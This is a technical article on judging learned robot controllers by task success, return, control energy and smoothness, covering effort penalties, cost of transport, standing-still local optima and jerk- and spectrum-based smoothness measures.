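# Smoothness, energy efficiency and robustness as measures of learned-controller quality

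## Learned controllers and what is meant by their quality

A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and computes commands for its motors many times a second. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, from equations that describe the machine. A learned controller is instead a function, usually a neural network, that gets its parameters from training. Researchers call this function a policy.

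Researchers judge a policy first by whether it completes its task. They often also report how much energy it uses, how smoothly it acts, and how much disturbances to its inputs change its actions. These measures are easy to compute and compare, but they are defined without reference to the task, so it is not obvious what a good score implies about the policy.

### The control loop

The half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot that exists only in simulation, is a simple example of the loop. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Half Cheetah*, the policy receives an observation of 17 numbers at each step: the height and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints, and the velocities of all these parts. It returns an action of six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each powered joint in the thighs, shins and feet. The physics simulator applies those torques for 0.05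 seconds and computes the robot's new state, meaning its complete physical condition. The policy then receives the next observation. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

An observation may leave out part of the state. By default, the half-cheetah's 17-number observation excludes the robot's horizontal position, so it does not show how far the robot has run.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, add one more signal to the loop. After every action the environment also produces a single number, the reward. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they define the return, in its simplest form, as the sum of the rewards up to the last step of the episode:

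G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used about the simplest procedure that works. Their policy was a matrix that multiplies the observation. They added a small random change to the matrix and ran an episode, then subtracted the same change from the original matrix and ran another. After repeating this with many random changes, they moved the matrix towards the versions that had earned more reward, in proportion to the difference. More common algorithms train neural networks and also learn to estimate how much reward will follow an action. In their basic form, all of these methods learn what the designers want only through the reward.

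Imitation learning needs no reward because the network learns from demonstrations. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, then trains the network to output a command close to the recorded one for each recorded observation. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, trained policies this way to push a bowl across a table, flip and serve a pancake, and fold a shirt. A cloned policy has no return unless somebody writes a reward function afterwards, so people have to judge it by what it achieved and how it moved.

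### Task success, return and manner of execution

Calling one policy better than another may mean that it reaches the goal more often (task success), collects more reward (return), or moves in a way people prefer (manner of execution). Energy use, smoothness and sensitivity to disturbed inputs all describe manner of execution.

Even task success, which sounds like a simple measure, requires someone to write down what counts as success. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot got the ice into the sink, but then hesitated for a few seconds with the cup above the table, put it down and tipped it over. Two of them judged the run a failure and the third judged it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore want researchers to set detailed criteria before the trials start, and to have someone who didn't write the criteria do the judging.

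Return still depends on a designer's judgment, even though a program computes it, because a designer wrote the formula. Designers tend to include terms for how the task is done. Sutton and Barto warn against something close to this when they say the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A few pages earlier in the same chapter, they describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and suggest a small negative reward at every step for jerky motion. The two passages are consistent if smooth motion is part of what the owner wants. But the return then combines placement and smoothness, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it came from placing objects.

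The standard simulated locomotion tasks mix speed with effort in the same way. For the half-cheetah the reward at each step is

r = v − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

where v is forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the six squared torques. Researchers call the subtracted part the control cost. Suppose one policy drives every joint at full torque and runs at 5.0 metres per second. Its control cost is 0.6 per step and its return is 4,400. Suppose a second policy uses half torque and runs at 4.6 metres per second. It pays 0.15 per step and ends with 4,450. The second policy has the higher return, although it covered 230 metres and the first covered 250. With a weight of 0.05 in place of 0.1, the returns become 4,700 and 4,525 and the order flips. Neither robot has moved any differently.

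Physics does not determine that weight. The default is five times the half-cheetah's in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation for a simulated four-legged robot, and one hundredth of the half-cheetah's in its *Hopper*, the documentation for a simulated one-legged robot.

| Simulated robot | Powered joints | Weight on squared action | Control cost per step at full torque |
|---|---|---|---|
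| Hopper | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ant | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

All three add forward speed to the reward with a weight of 1, so the last column also gives the speed, in metres per second, that would offset the penalty for full torque. The effort penalty is very small for the hopper and very large for the ant. The weight on effort can also differ between software packages for the same robot. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) used a hopper from another collection of tasks, with a weight of 0.005. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load their own robot to start with a weight of zero and raise it as needed. That is sensible advice for getting a robot to walk, but it makes the resulting return a poor measure of whether low-effort policies are better. Whenever the return includes an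 effort penalty, part of any agreement between low effort and high return comes from the penalty itself.

Designers also choose how to combine the terms. In ManiSkill, another simulation suite, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant* multiplies the terms for moving and standing by an effort term, (4 + c)/5, where c lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for actions near zero. Full torque therefore reduces the reward by at most a fifth, and saving effort adds no reward unless the ant also moves and stands as required.

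Several of these tasks also add a constant reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen, and this constant can outweigh the rest of the reward. Mania and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that receives 5 points per step while upright. If it stands still for 1,000 steps, it receives 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the actions that keep it upright. Earlier researchers had treated a return of 2,500 or 5,280 as showing that an algorithm had learned the task. Mania and colleagues did not consider such thresholds meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000 instead. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) similarly notes that return for the hopper and the ant is almost a linear function of episode length when a fall ends the episode.

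One remedy is to keep the reward terms separate. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's software for these tasks, reports each term alongside the total. The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* makes the reward itself a pair of numbers, one for running forward and one for control cost. The usual half-cheetah return is one weighted sum of the pair, with weights of 1.0 for running forward and 0.1 for control cost.

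### Why people look beyond success

Controllers can also be judged by success rate alone, instead of by return, which mixes several quantities. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe success rate as the dominant metric in robot learning, especially for physical experiments, but they think it leaves out too much.

A success rate records only whether each run succeeded, so it can hide how much of the task a policy completed. One pancake policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, although it flipped the pancake in all 23. The failures came afterwards, mostly in lifting the pancake again.

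Trials on physical robots are also slow and expensive, so researchers run few of them. Two other pancake policies succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83 per cent) and 11 of 17 (65 per cent). Starting from no preference between the policies, Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated an 11 per cent probability that the lower-scoring one was actually better, although many readers would take the difference as a clear win. Ten times as many trials with about the same percentages would almost eliminate that doubt, but few laboratories will run a robot that often. A measure that gives a continuous value for every run could yield more information from the same number of trials, provided that value is related to what people care about.

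Reinforcement learning policies often send motors commands that swing rapidly back and forth. According to *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), this causes visible shaking, higher power consumption, overheating and sometimes broken hardware. In the team's test flights, an earlier learned controller for a small drone drew 22.87 amps on average, while policies the team had trained to act smoothly drew 4.86. The smooth policies followed the pilot's commands less accurately, with a mean error of 9.28 degrees per second compared with 5.19 for the earlier controller, but the team considered this acceptable for flight. A success rate that counted both controllers as flying would not reflect the differences in current or accuracy.

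People who share a room with a robot may also care how it moves, because a sudden lurch near someone's hand matters even if the robot puts the cup in the right place.

### Three uses of a measure

What a measure of manner needs to track depends on how people use it. The least demanding use is choosing between policies that both succeed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray, one with 13 successes in 20 runs and the other with 14. That difference is too small to show which policy succeeds more often. Among the successful runs, the policy with 14 moved more smoothly by both of the measures they applied, so a buyer who wants a calm robot has a reason to pick it. For this use, the measure only has to track something the buyer values and does not have to predict success, because the trials already measured success directly.

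Diagnosing a policy's faults requires more information than whether each run succeeded. In the bowl-pushing task, two successful runs of the same policy scored −2.72 and −11.13 on SPARC, a smoothness measure on which values closer to zero mean smoother motion. In the smoother run, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, it moved back and forth above the bowl before making contact and took 15 seconds. An engineer can use the odd score to choose which recording to watch. But a measure can only help find faults that affect its value. When the two energy-bar policies failed, one mostly fumbled the grasp, while the other picked up the bar every time and then carried it away from the tray or put it down somewhere else. The team found this by watching the runs. The smoothness figures could not have revealed either fault because they came from successful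 runs only.

Designers can also train on the measure. They can put it in the reward, as with the control cost or Sutton and Barto's penalty for jerky motion, or add it directly to the training objective, as Mysore and colleagues did. This is by far the most demanding use of a measure, because training searches a vast space of policies for whatever scores well, including policies nobody had in mind, whereas an engineer comparing two finished policies considers only candidates already built for the task.

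### The controller that always outputs zero

One of those candidates is very easy to write down. Take the policy that returns zero for every motor, whatever the observation:

π(o) = 0 for every observation o

A controller that always outputs zero has zero control energy, measured as the sum of squared actions. Its action jerk, the third difference of the action signal, a₍t+3₎ − 3a₍t+2₎ + 3a₍t+1₎ − a₍t₎, is also zero. Adding a disturbance δ to the observation does not change the action, so the policy sensitivity ‖π(o + δ) − π(o)‖ is zero too. None of these quantities can have a magnitude below zero, so this controller has the best possible score on all three, and no weighted sum of them can rank another policy above it. However, it cannot make a robot arm pick up a cup or keep a drone in the air.

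A controller that applies no torque could still do reasonably well on some returns. An ant in Gymnasium earns 1 point per step as long as its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high. If a limp ant stayed within those limits for a whole episode, it would lose no points to the control cost and at most about 39 to contact forces, so it would score between about 960 and 1,000. An ant using full torque on all eight joints would have to run at about 4 metres per second to match that score.

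Ordinary training can produce controllers much like this one. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, studied policies that output target joint angles, with a simple low-level controller supplying the torques. They found that training easily got stuck on a constant set of targets that kept the robot standing. Like the zero output, a constant output has zero action jerk and zero policy sensitivity, though the motors may still have to work to hold the robot up. In a separate experiment, they raised the bonus for staying upright from 1 to 5 per step, and a two-legged walker learned to balance without ever stepping forward. With no bonus, it failed to discover a basic walk. These robots stood still because of the bonus for not falling, not because of any measure of smoothness.

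Measures of this kind therefore cannot be used alone, and evaluators also have to check whether the robot did the task. The example does not show that the measures are worthless, because it concerns one extreme policy that any test of task success would reject. Finding out whether policies that score well on these measures also tend to do the task better requires measuring policies that attempt it.

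## Control energy as a sign of good behaviour

Energy use affects how long a robot's battery lasts and how hot its motors get, so it is worth measuring whether or not it predicts success. But researchers compute it in several ways, and a policy can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Squared actions, torque and power

The simplest measure of control energy is the sum of squared actions, Σ a², over all motors and time steps. Computing it requires only the policy's output. The half-cheetah's control cost is of this kind.

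Squared torque, Σ τ², sums the square of each motor's torque. It has a physical basis because an electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and current heats the windings in proportion to its square. A motor therefore consumes power even while holding a joint still. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) accordingly labels its squared-torque penalty "stationary power".

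Mechanical power is torque times joint velocity, P = Σ τq̇. It measures how fast the motors do work on the limbs, so a motionless joint contributes nothing, however large the torque. Power is negative when a motor brakes a moving limb, and there is no agreed way to count negative power. Suppose a motor delivers 20 watts for one second and absorbs 20 watts for the next. The plain sum is zero joules, the sum of absolute values is 40, and the positive part alone is 20. The plain sum would be right only if the motor returned all of its braking energy to the battery. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) used the absolute value for another reason, to stop the policy from earning reward from errors in the simulated contacts.

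A better estimate of battery drain includes heat and friction. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model for a small four-legged robot with 12 motors. Each joint loses (τ + τ_f)² / 4.81 watts as heat, where τ is the joint's torque and τ_f is the torque needed to overcome friction. Friction takes a further τ_f q̇ watts, where q̇ is the joint's velocity. A joint that holds 1 newton-metre without moving has no mechanical power but loses about 0.21 watts as heat, rising to about 0.83 watts at 2 newton-metres.

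### When the action is a target position

Many walking policies output target joint angles instead of torques, and a low-level controller converts each angle into a torque:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

q is the joint's angle and q̇ its velocity. K_p sets how strongly the motor pulls the joint towards the target, and K_d sets how strongly it damps the motion, so the joint behaves as if a damped spring connected it to the target. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, set K_p to 50 newton-metres per radian for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kilograms.

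When actions are target joint positions, measured as offsets from the normal standing posture, squared actions measure how far the targets lie from that posture rather than how much torque the motors supply. For example, a knee motor might supply 50 newton-metres for each radian between the knee and its target. If the action is 0 and the robot's weight pushes the knee 0.2 radians away from its target, the motor supplies 10 newton-metres, although the squared action is zero. If the action is 0.4 and the knee already rests at 0.4, the motor supplies no torque, although the squared action is 0.16. An engineer could choose a different reference posture and change every score without changing any movement.

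The joints need not reach their target angles. On Solo12 the measured angles did not reach the targets, and Aractingi and colleagues warn against interpreting the targets as positions to be reached. Hwangbo and colleagues make a similar point about ANYmal, whose policy uses the gap between the target and measured angles to generate forces.

Squared actions can also misrepresent energy use when a machine has different kinds of motor. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) concerns a robot with wheels and propellers. Equal commands to the two count equally in a sum of squares but use different amounts of electrical power, so the training reward uses calibrated power functions for each. Some reward functions include both a squared-action term and a power term. The code for a simulated humanoid in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy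 Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) has one term for squared actions and another, named "electricity cost", that multiplies actions by joint velocities.

### Cost of transport

For machines that travel, engineers often divide energy by weight times distance. At a steady speed this is the same as

cost of transport = P / (m g v)

where P is power, m is mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and v is speed. The units cancel, which allows comparisons between machines and animals of different sizes. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Imitation Learning*, give a range of about 0.5 to 1.5 for modern legged robots and 0.2 to 0.5 for comparable land mammals.

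Consider a 50-kilogram robot that can stand, walk or run:

| Behaviour | Power | Speed | Cost of transport | Energy to cover 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100 W | 0 m/s | Unbounded | Never arrives |
| Walking | 250 W | 1 m/s | 0.51 | 25 kJ |
| Running | 600 W | 3 m/s | 0.41 | 20 kJ |

Standing uses the least power and running the most. Cost of transport reverses this order because it divides by distance and so accounts for travel, which is part of the task. The more useful order depends on the job. A robot waiting at a door should stand, and one delivering a parcel 100 metres away would save 5 kilojoules by running.

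Cost of transport doesn't measure whether the robot went to the right place or kept to the requested speed. If its owner asked for 1 metre per second, running is the wrong behaviour even at a cost of transport of 0.41.

Ma and colleagues had to deal with several such gaps when they added a cost-of-transport penalty to the reward for a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. A policy could have lowered its penalty by steering round obstacles, so they counted only speed in the commanded direction. They also kept the penalty finite by treating any speed below 0.1 metres per second as 0.1. With that floor, the standing robot in the table would have a cost of transport of 2.04.

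In their version, a motionless robot would get the best possible score instead of the worst. They counted only positive mechanical power, which is zero if no joint moves, and zero divided by the floor speed is still zero. The reward for following the commanded velocity therefore has to keep the robot from standing still, and they also left out forward commands below 0.5 metres per second at this stage of training. A separate height term prevented the robot from crawling, which the energy penalty would otherwise have encouraged on flat ground.

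### The case for saving energy

Animals change gait as they speed up, and biologists have long explained this by energy use. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a learned controller would find the same gaits if training rewarded it for moving at a set speed with little energy. They used the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, and gave the policy no recorded motions or preset footfall patterns. The reward at each step was

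r = −20 |v − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20 v*

where v is forward speed, v* is the target speed, v_y is sideways speed, ω is the turning rate and τ·q̇ is mechanical power. The last term is a bonus for not having fallen.

With these weights, the energy term has little influence over whether the robot moves and mostly affects how it moves. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, a robot standing still scores zero, because it loses 18 points for its speed error and gains 18 for staying up. A robot moving at exactly the target speed gains the same 18 points and loses only the energy penalty, which would reach 18 points at 450 watts.

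Fu and colleagues trained separate policies for 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second, which learned to walk, trot and bounce respectively. They compared these policies in simulation with a conventional controller that plans forces a short time ahead and follows a hand-set footfall pattern. The learned walk used 65 per cent less energy per metre, the trot 47 per cent less and the bounce 3 per cent less. The conventional controller did not directly optimise energy, which partly explains the first two differences. The policies produced the same footfall patterns on the physical robot. They averaged 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second over three trials each, the last being 14 per cent above its target speed.

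The more persuasive evidence comes from policies trained without the energy term. All of them tapped their feet at high frequency, which can burn out real motors, and one fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. The energy penalty therefore prevented a kind of movement that would have failed on hardware, as well as saving electricity.

But penalising energy does not guarantee that training will produce economical movement. When Fu and colleagues kept the energy term but trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. The good gaits also required slightly uneven terrain. When they trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted even at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. They had to use the three single-speed policies as teachers to get the full set of gaits.

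Newer work on humanoids supports that qualification. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, which has 29 powered joints. All had the same ordinary effort penalty. For some, the simulator also tilted gravity forwards by up to 5 degrees early in training, as if the robot were going downhill, and the reward temporarily discouraged positive motor work. Neither aid remained in the last phase of training. Across five training runs, the policies trained with these aids had a cost of transport 6.8 to 15.2 per cent lower than the others and followed the commanded speed just as well.

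Training with only an effort penalty had therefore left the gait using more energy than it needed. The same result also shows a limit of energy as a measure, because ranking these policies by cost of transport would not show which followed commands better. On the physical robot, the saving was 16.3 per cent when training also rewarded resemblance to human walking. Without that reward it was 4.5 per cent, which is within the variation between trials.

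Raising the weight on energy saves more power but costs accuracy. Aractingi and colleagues trained Solo12 policies with increasing weights on their heat-and-friction penalty, then ran each in simulation for five seconds at a commanded 1.5 metres per second:

| Weight on power loss | Average power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
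| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

Here, policies that use less power are always less accurate. Aractingi and colleagues thought a weight of 3 or 4 attractive because it reduces power by more than 30 per cent with a modest loss of accuracy. They considered training to have failed at weights above 10, so they would have rejected the policy with the lowest power in the table.

The choice of energy measure also mattered. The more common combination of penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration produced a policy that drew 15.5 watts with an error of 0.122. Penalising power loss instead, with a weight of 2, produced a policy that drew 12.0 watts with almost the same error.

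### Learning to stand still

If the effort penalty is too high, a robot may never learn to walk. Hwangbo and colleagues found that low penalties on joint torque and velocity led to unnatural motion, while high ones led to standing. They explain the standing as a local minimum, a policy that is better than any slightly different one. Early attempts at a step incur the effort penalty but do little for the robot's speed, so small changes to a standing policy tend to make it worse.

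Their remedy was to start with weak penalties. They multiplied every penalty except those for the task itself by a factor that started at 0.3, and they raised this factor to the power 0.997 after each training iteration, which moved it towards 1. The factor is about 0.41 after 100 iterations and 0.76 after 500. The robot first learns to move, and training then refines the movement.

Aractingi and colleagues saw Solo12 policies neglect the commanded velocity and stand still for the same reason, so they raised their penalties gradually from zero. Without this schedule, policies kept the penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to make a series of planned contacts with the ground or with objects, also starts some penalties at zero. It raises them with the difficulty level, which goes up only when the policy has completed at least ten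 stages of the task by the end of an episode.

Fu and colleagues used no penalty schedule. Their robot learned to stand still by about epoch 500 of 15,000, and then began to move. This is consistent with a reward that was much higher for moving at the target speed than for standing. A gradual schedule can help training reach a walking policy if walking is better than standing under the full penalties. If standing is still the best policy at that point, the schedule only delays the robot from learning to stand still.

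The robot may also put off moving. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a four-legged robot had to be at a given place by the end of the episode, and it received larger penalties while walking than while standing. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then suddenly run. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards and penalties, giving them less weight, so the same effort is penalized less if it comes later. Delaying that effort doesn't save battery energy, and *Advanced Skills* notes that real energy consumption calls for no discounting.

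### Ending the episode early

Simulated walking tasks usually stop the episode when the robot falls. This saves computing time, but it is risky if the reward is mostly negative. A half-trained policy that loses 2 points at every step would lose 2,000 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps, but only 40 if it fell at step 20. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) uses a simulated pendulum to show that combining negative rewards with early termination creates false optima, where the best nearby strategy is to end the episode as soon as possible.

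An extra penalty for falling can correct this if it is large enough, which in the example means more than 1,960 points. Hwangbo and colleagues fixed their penalty at 1 and scaled all their other cost terms to suit it.

The alternative is a bonus for every time step without a fall, as in Fu and colleagues' reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots from human motion, still uses one to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. The size of this bonus also needs care, since Reda and colleagues' two-legged walker learned to balance without stepping when the bonus was 5 per time step.

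*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains one policy for robots with many different bodies, replaces any negative sum of its main reward terms with zero, so a robot can no longer avoid negative reward by falling. But a policy with a sum of -1 then gets the same reward as one with a sum of -100, so at that stage the reward does not favour the less wasteful policy.

Energy penalties can fail less visibly when designers use termination to enforce safety limits. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, treating a broken limit as a chance that the episode ends, which scales down the reward. If heavy power use brings a 5-point penalty but also breaks a limit that scales the reward by 0.2, the robot loses only 1 point, so the penalty is weakest exactly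 when power use is excessive. They avoid this by rewarding low power with a bounded, non-negative bonus. Breaking a limit shrinks that bonus, which leaves the robot worse off.

### Efficient walkers on easy ground

Some machines walk with almost no control energy. Choi and colleagues describe simple two-legged mechanisms that engineers have built to walk down a shallow slope without motors. Gravity supplies the energy, and the legs swing and land at the right moments because of their shape and mass. These machines use as little control energy as the controller that always outputs zero, but they also complete a task.

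These walkers perform a very narrow task, however. According to Ma and colleagues, the builders tune each walker to a particular slope, and a small change of angle is enough to stop it working. The Cornell walker, which Collins and colleagues described in 2005, used the same principle with small motors added and walked about as energy-efficiently as a human. Ma and colleagues point out that it did so only on flat ground and under very constrained conditions. A walker can therefore have a low cost of transport on flat ground and still be unable to cross a doorstep.

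Their own study measures how this trade-off changes with terrain in a learned controller. They gave the eight thigh and calf joints of the simulated Go2 springs whose torque depends only on the joint's angle. The policy decides the total torque, the spring supplies what it can, and the motor supplies the remainder. Training adjusted the springs and the policy together, with this reward:

r_total = r_base − α × cost of transport

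The first part rewards following commands and staying stable, and the weight α sets how much energy counts relative to it. Ma and colleagues chose α separately for flat ground and for six levels of rougher terrain. They started from a policy that could already walk on all of them, trained it for 10,000 more iterations with a trial value of α, and measured the error in its speed. They then adjusted α, keeping that error within 0.01 metres per second of the original policy's error of about 0.1.

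The weights that passed this test fell from 2.0 on flat ground to 0.5 on level 3 and 0.1 on level 6. On flat ground a robot can repeat nearly the same stride, which suits a fixed spring. Rough ground requires irregular corrections that only the motors can provide, so a large weight on saving energy soon harms tracking.

The savings followed the same pattern. On flat ground the springs supplied 95 per cent of the mechanical power, reducing the motors' share from 21.7 watts to 1.1. On level 6 they supplied 13 per cent. These percentages are relative to each policy's own demand. Without its springs, the flat-ground policy would be less efficient than a comparison policy trained without springs, which needed only 18.5 watts in total. The power figures exclude heat and friction, so they count a motor holding a joint still against its spring as using no power.

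Ma and colleagues then tried each policy on the other terrains. On flat ground, the flat-terrain policy offloaded 95 per cent of its power, compared with 28 per cent for the policy trained on level 6. On hard terrain, the flat-terrain policy followed commands substantially less accurately, while policies trained on hard terrain stayed accurate on every terrain. Anyone choosing between the two by their efficiency on a laboratory floor would have picked the one that copes worse with rough ground.

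Efficiency may not be what made the flat-terrain policy fragile. Ma and colleagues attribute its larger savings, and its loss of accuracy on difficult ground, to its energy weight, which was 20 times that of the level-6 policy. But it was also trained only on flat ground for its last 10,000 iterations, and a policy can lose skills that training no longer exercises. Training another policy on flat ground with a weight of 0.1, and testing it on level 6, would help separate the two explanations.

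## Smoothness of actions and movements

"Smooth" can describe either the sequence of commands that a policy sends to the motors or the resulting movement. The motors, the mass of the limbs and any contact with the world affect how commands become movement, so a robot can move smoothly even when its policy sends jerky commands, or the reverse.

### Smooth commands and smooth motion

When a sine-wave force pushes a mass back and forth on a frictionless track, the mass moves F / (m(2πf)²) to either side of its centre, where F is the peak force, m the mass and f the frequency. With a peak force of 1 newton, a 1-kilogram mass moves 25 millimetres to either side at one cycle per second and 0.25 millimetres at ten. A 10-kilogram mass moves only 0.025 millimetres at ten cycles per second. Engineers call this effect low-pass filtering, because it mostly removes fast changes while letting slow ones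 through. At ten cycles per second the heavier mass would look still, although the average squared force is the same as at one cycle per second.

In the other direction, a perfectly constant command can drive a gripper into a table, where it stops dead.

Flageat, Arulkumaran and Bharath (2020), in *Incorporating Human Priors into Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, measured the smoothness of the commands, joints and hand separately on a simulated three-joint arm that reached for targets. A policy trained with a penalty on changes in hand velocity had the smoothest hand, with an average change of 0.73 per step. A policy trained with a penalty on effort had a rougher hand, at 0.81, but its commands changed by only 0.73 per step, compared with 0.97 for the first policy. Both were smoother than a policy trained without penalties, at 1.01 for the hand and 1.52 for the commands. Which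 of the two penalized policies counts as smoother depends on whether protecting the gearbox or keeping a held object steady matters more.

### Measures of the commands

The simplest measure is the action rate, the size of the change from one action to the next. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with the second and third differences:

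first difference (action rate): a₍t₎ − a₍t−1₎

second difference: a₍t₎ − 2a₍t−1₎ + a₍t−2₎

third difference (the action jerk defined earlier): the change in the second difference from one step to the next

Researchers usually square these differences and average them over a run, though Ahmed and colleagues report the standard deviation of the third difference. A command that rises steadily has a constant action rate and zero action jerk.

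Higher-order differences give far more weight to fast oscillation. At 50 commands per second, a command that swings between −1 and 1 once a second has a first difference of at most 0.13 and a third difference of at most 0.002. A command that flips between −1 and 1 at every step has a first difference of 2 and a third difference of 8. The fast oscillation therefore scores about 16 times as high as the slow one on action rate, and about 4,000 times as high on action jerk.

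This complicates comparisons between penalties. Ahmed and colleagues gave all three squared differences the same weight, 0.1, so that they could compare them directly. But for the command that flips at every step, the penalty per motor is 0.4 with the first difference and 6.4 with the third. Some of the extra smoothness they obtained with the third difference may therefore come from the stronger penalty.

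The name "action jerk" can also mislead. If the action is a target position, its third difference corresponds to the jerk of that target. But if the action is a force on a free mass, it is proportional to acceleration, so its first difference corresponds to the jerk of the movement, and its third difference to the fifth derivative of position. The half-cheetah and the hopper, two of the robots in Ahmed's experiments, take torques as actions.

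Mysore and colleagues measure all frequencies together. A Fourier transform rewrites the command signal as a sum of sine waves, and the smoothness score is their average amplitude weighted by frequency:

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × Σ M_i f_i

Here f_i is the frequency of the i-th wave, M_i its amplitude, n the number of waves and f_s the sampling frequency. Lower scores mean smoother commands. Engineers had previously looked for high peaks in the spectrum, but Mysore and colleagues found that neural network controllers often produced a spread of frequencies with no distinct peak.

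The score depends on the length of the recording. Suppose a command contains a single 10-hertz wave of amplitude 0.5, recorded at 50 samples per second. Ten seconds of recording gives 250 frequencies and a score of 0.0008, while 20 seconds of the same command gives 500 frequencies and a score of 0.0004. Some software leaves the amplitudes unscaled, so they grow with the length of the recording. The length then cancels out, and both recordings score 0.2. Mysore and colleagues warn that scores from different control problems are not necessarily comparable. For a fair comparison, the recording length, sampling rate and software also have to match.

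### Measures of the motion

For the movement itself, the traditional quantity is the integral of squared jerk:

J = ∫ ‖d³x/dt³‖² dt

where x is position. J depends heavily on speed. A robot that makes exactly the same movement in half the time has 32 times the squared jerk, and one that covers twice the distance in the same time has four times as much. A slow, hesitant robot can therefore get a better score than a quick and fluent one.

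Log dimensionless jerk removes this dependence by multiplying J by the cube of the duration T and dividing by the square of the peak speed:

LDLJ = −ln( (T³ / v_peak²) × J )

Values closer to zero mean smoother movement. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, 2015), a paper on assessing patients' movements, gives about −6 as normal for a healthy person reaching from one point to another. Its printed formula has T⁵ in place of T³, which would give the result units of seconds squared and make slow movements look less smooth. The formula with T³ comes from *Estimating Movement Smoothness From Inertial Measurement Units* (Melendez-Calderon, Shirota and Balasubramanian, 2021).

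The same paper shows how much the normalisation matters. It applies three jerk measures to the arm movements of one stroke patient over 30 training sessions. The patient got worse by root-mean-square jerk, did not change by mean absolute jerk, and improved by LDLJ.

LDLJ is sensitive to sensor noise because each derivative amplifies it. Slow movements are affected most because their signal is weaker relative to the same noise. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that noise could severely distort LDLJ even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. They recommend SPARC instead, which remained reliable at ratios as low as 10.

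SPARC starts from the speed of the hand over time, v(t), and takes the Fourier transform of that. Dividing the spectrum by its value at zero frequency gives a curve V̂(ω) that starts at 1. SPARC is the length of this curve up to a cut-off frequency ω_c, with a minus sign:

SPARC = −∫₀^ω_c √( (1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)² ) dω

A single rise and fall in speed gives a curve that drops to near zero with few bumps. Stops and restarts add bumps that make the curve longer. A healthy person's reach scores about −1.6.

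The cut-off is the highest frequency at which V̂ reaches a threshold, up to a cap. *Older Adult Movement Assessment Through Rehabilitation Software for Upper Limb Exoskeleton* uses a threshold of 0.05 and a cap of 20 hertz. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, use the same threshold but a cap of 10 hertz. A strong 12-hertz tremor would lower the score with the 20-hertz cap but would not directly affect it with the 10-hertz cap.

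The table compares the measures for a signal that changes gradually between samples. "Stretched" means the signal keeps its shape but lasts twice as long.

| Measure | Stretched to twice the duration | Twice the sampling rate | A change that leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate, mean square | 1/4 | 1/4 | Adding a constant to every action |
| Action jerk, mean square | 1/64 | 1/64 | Adding a steady ramp |
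| Mysore's smoothness score | 1/4 | 1/4 | Playing the commands backwards |
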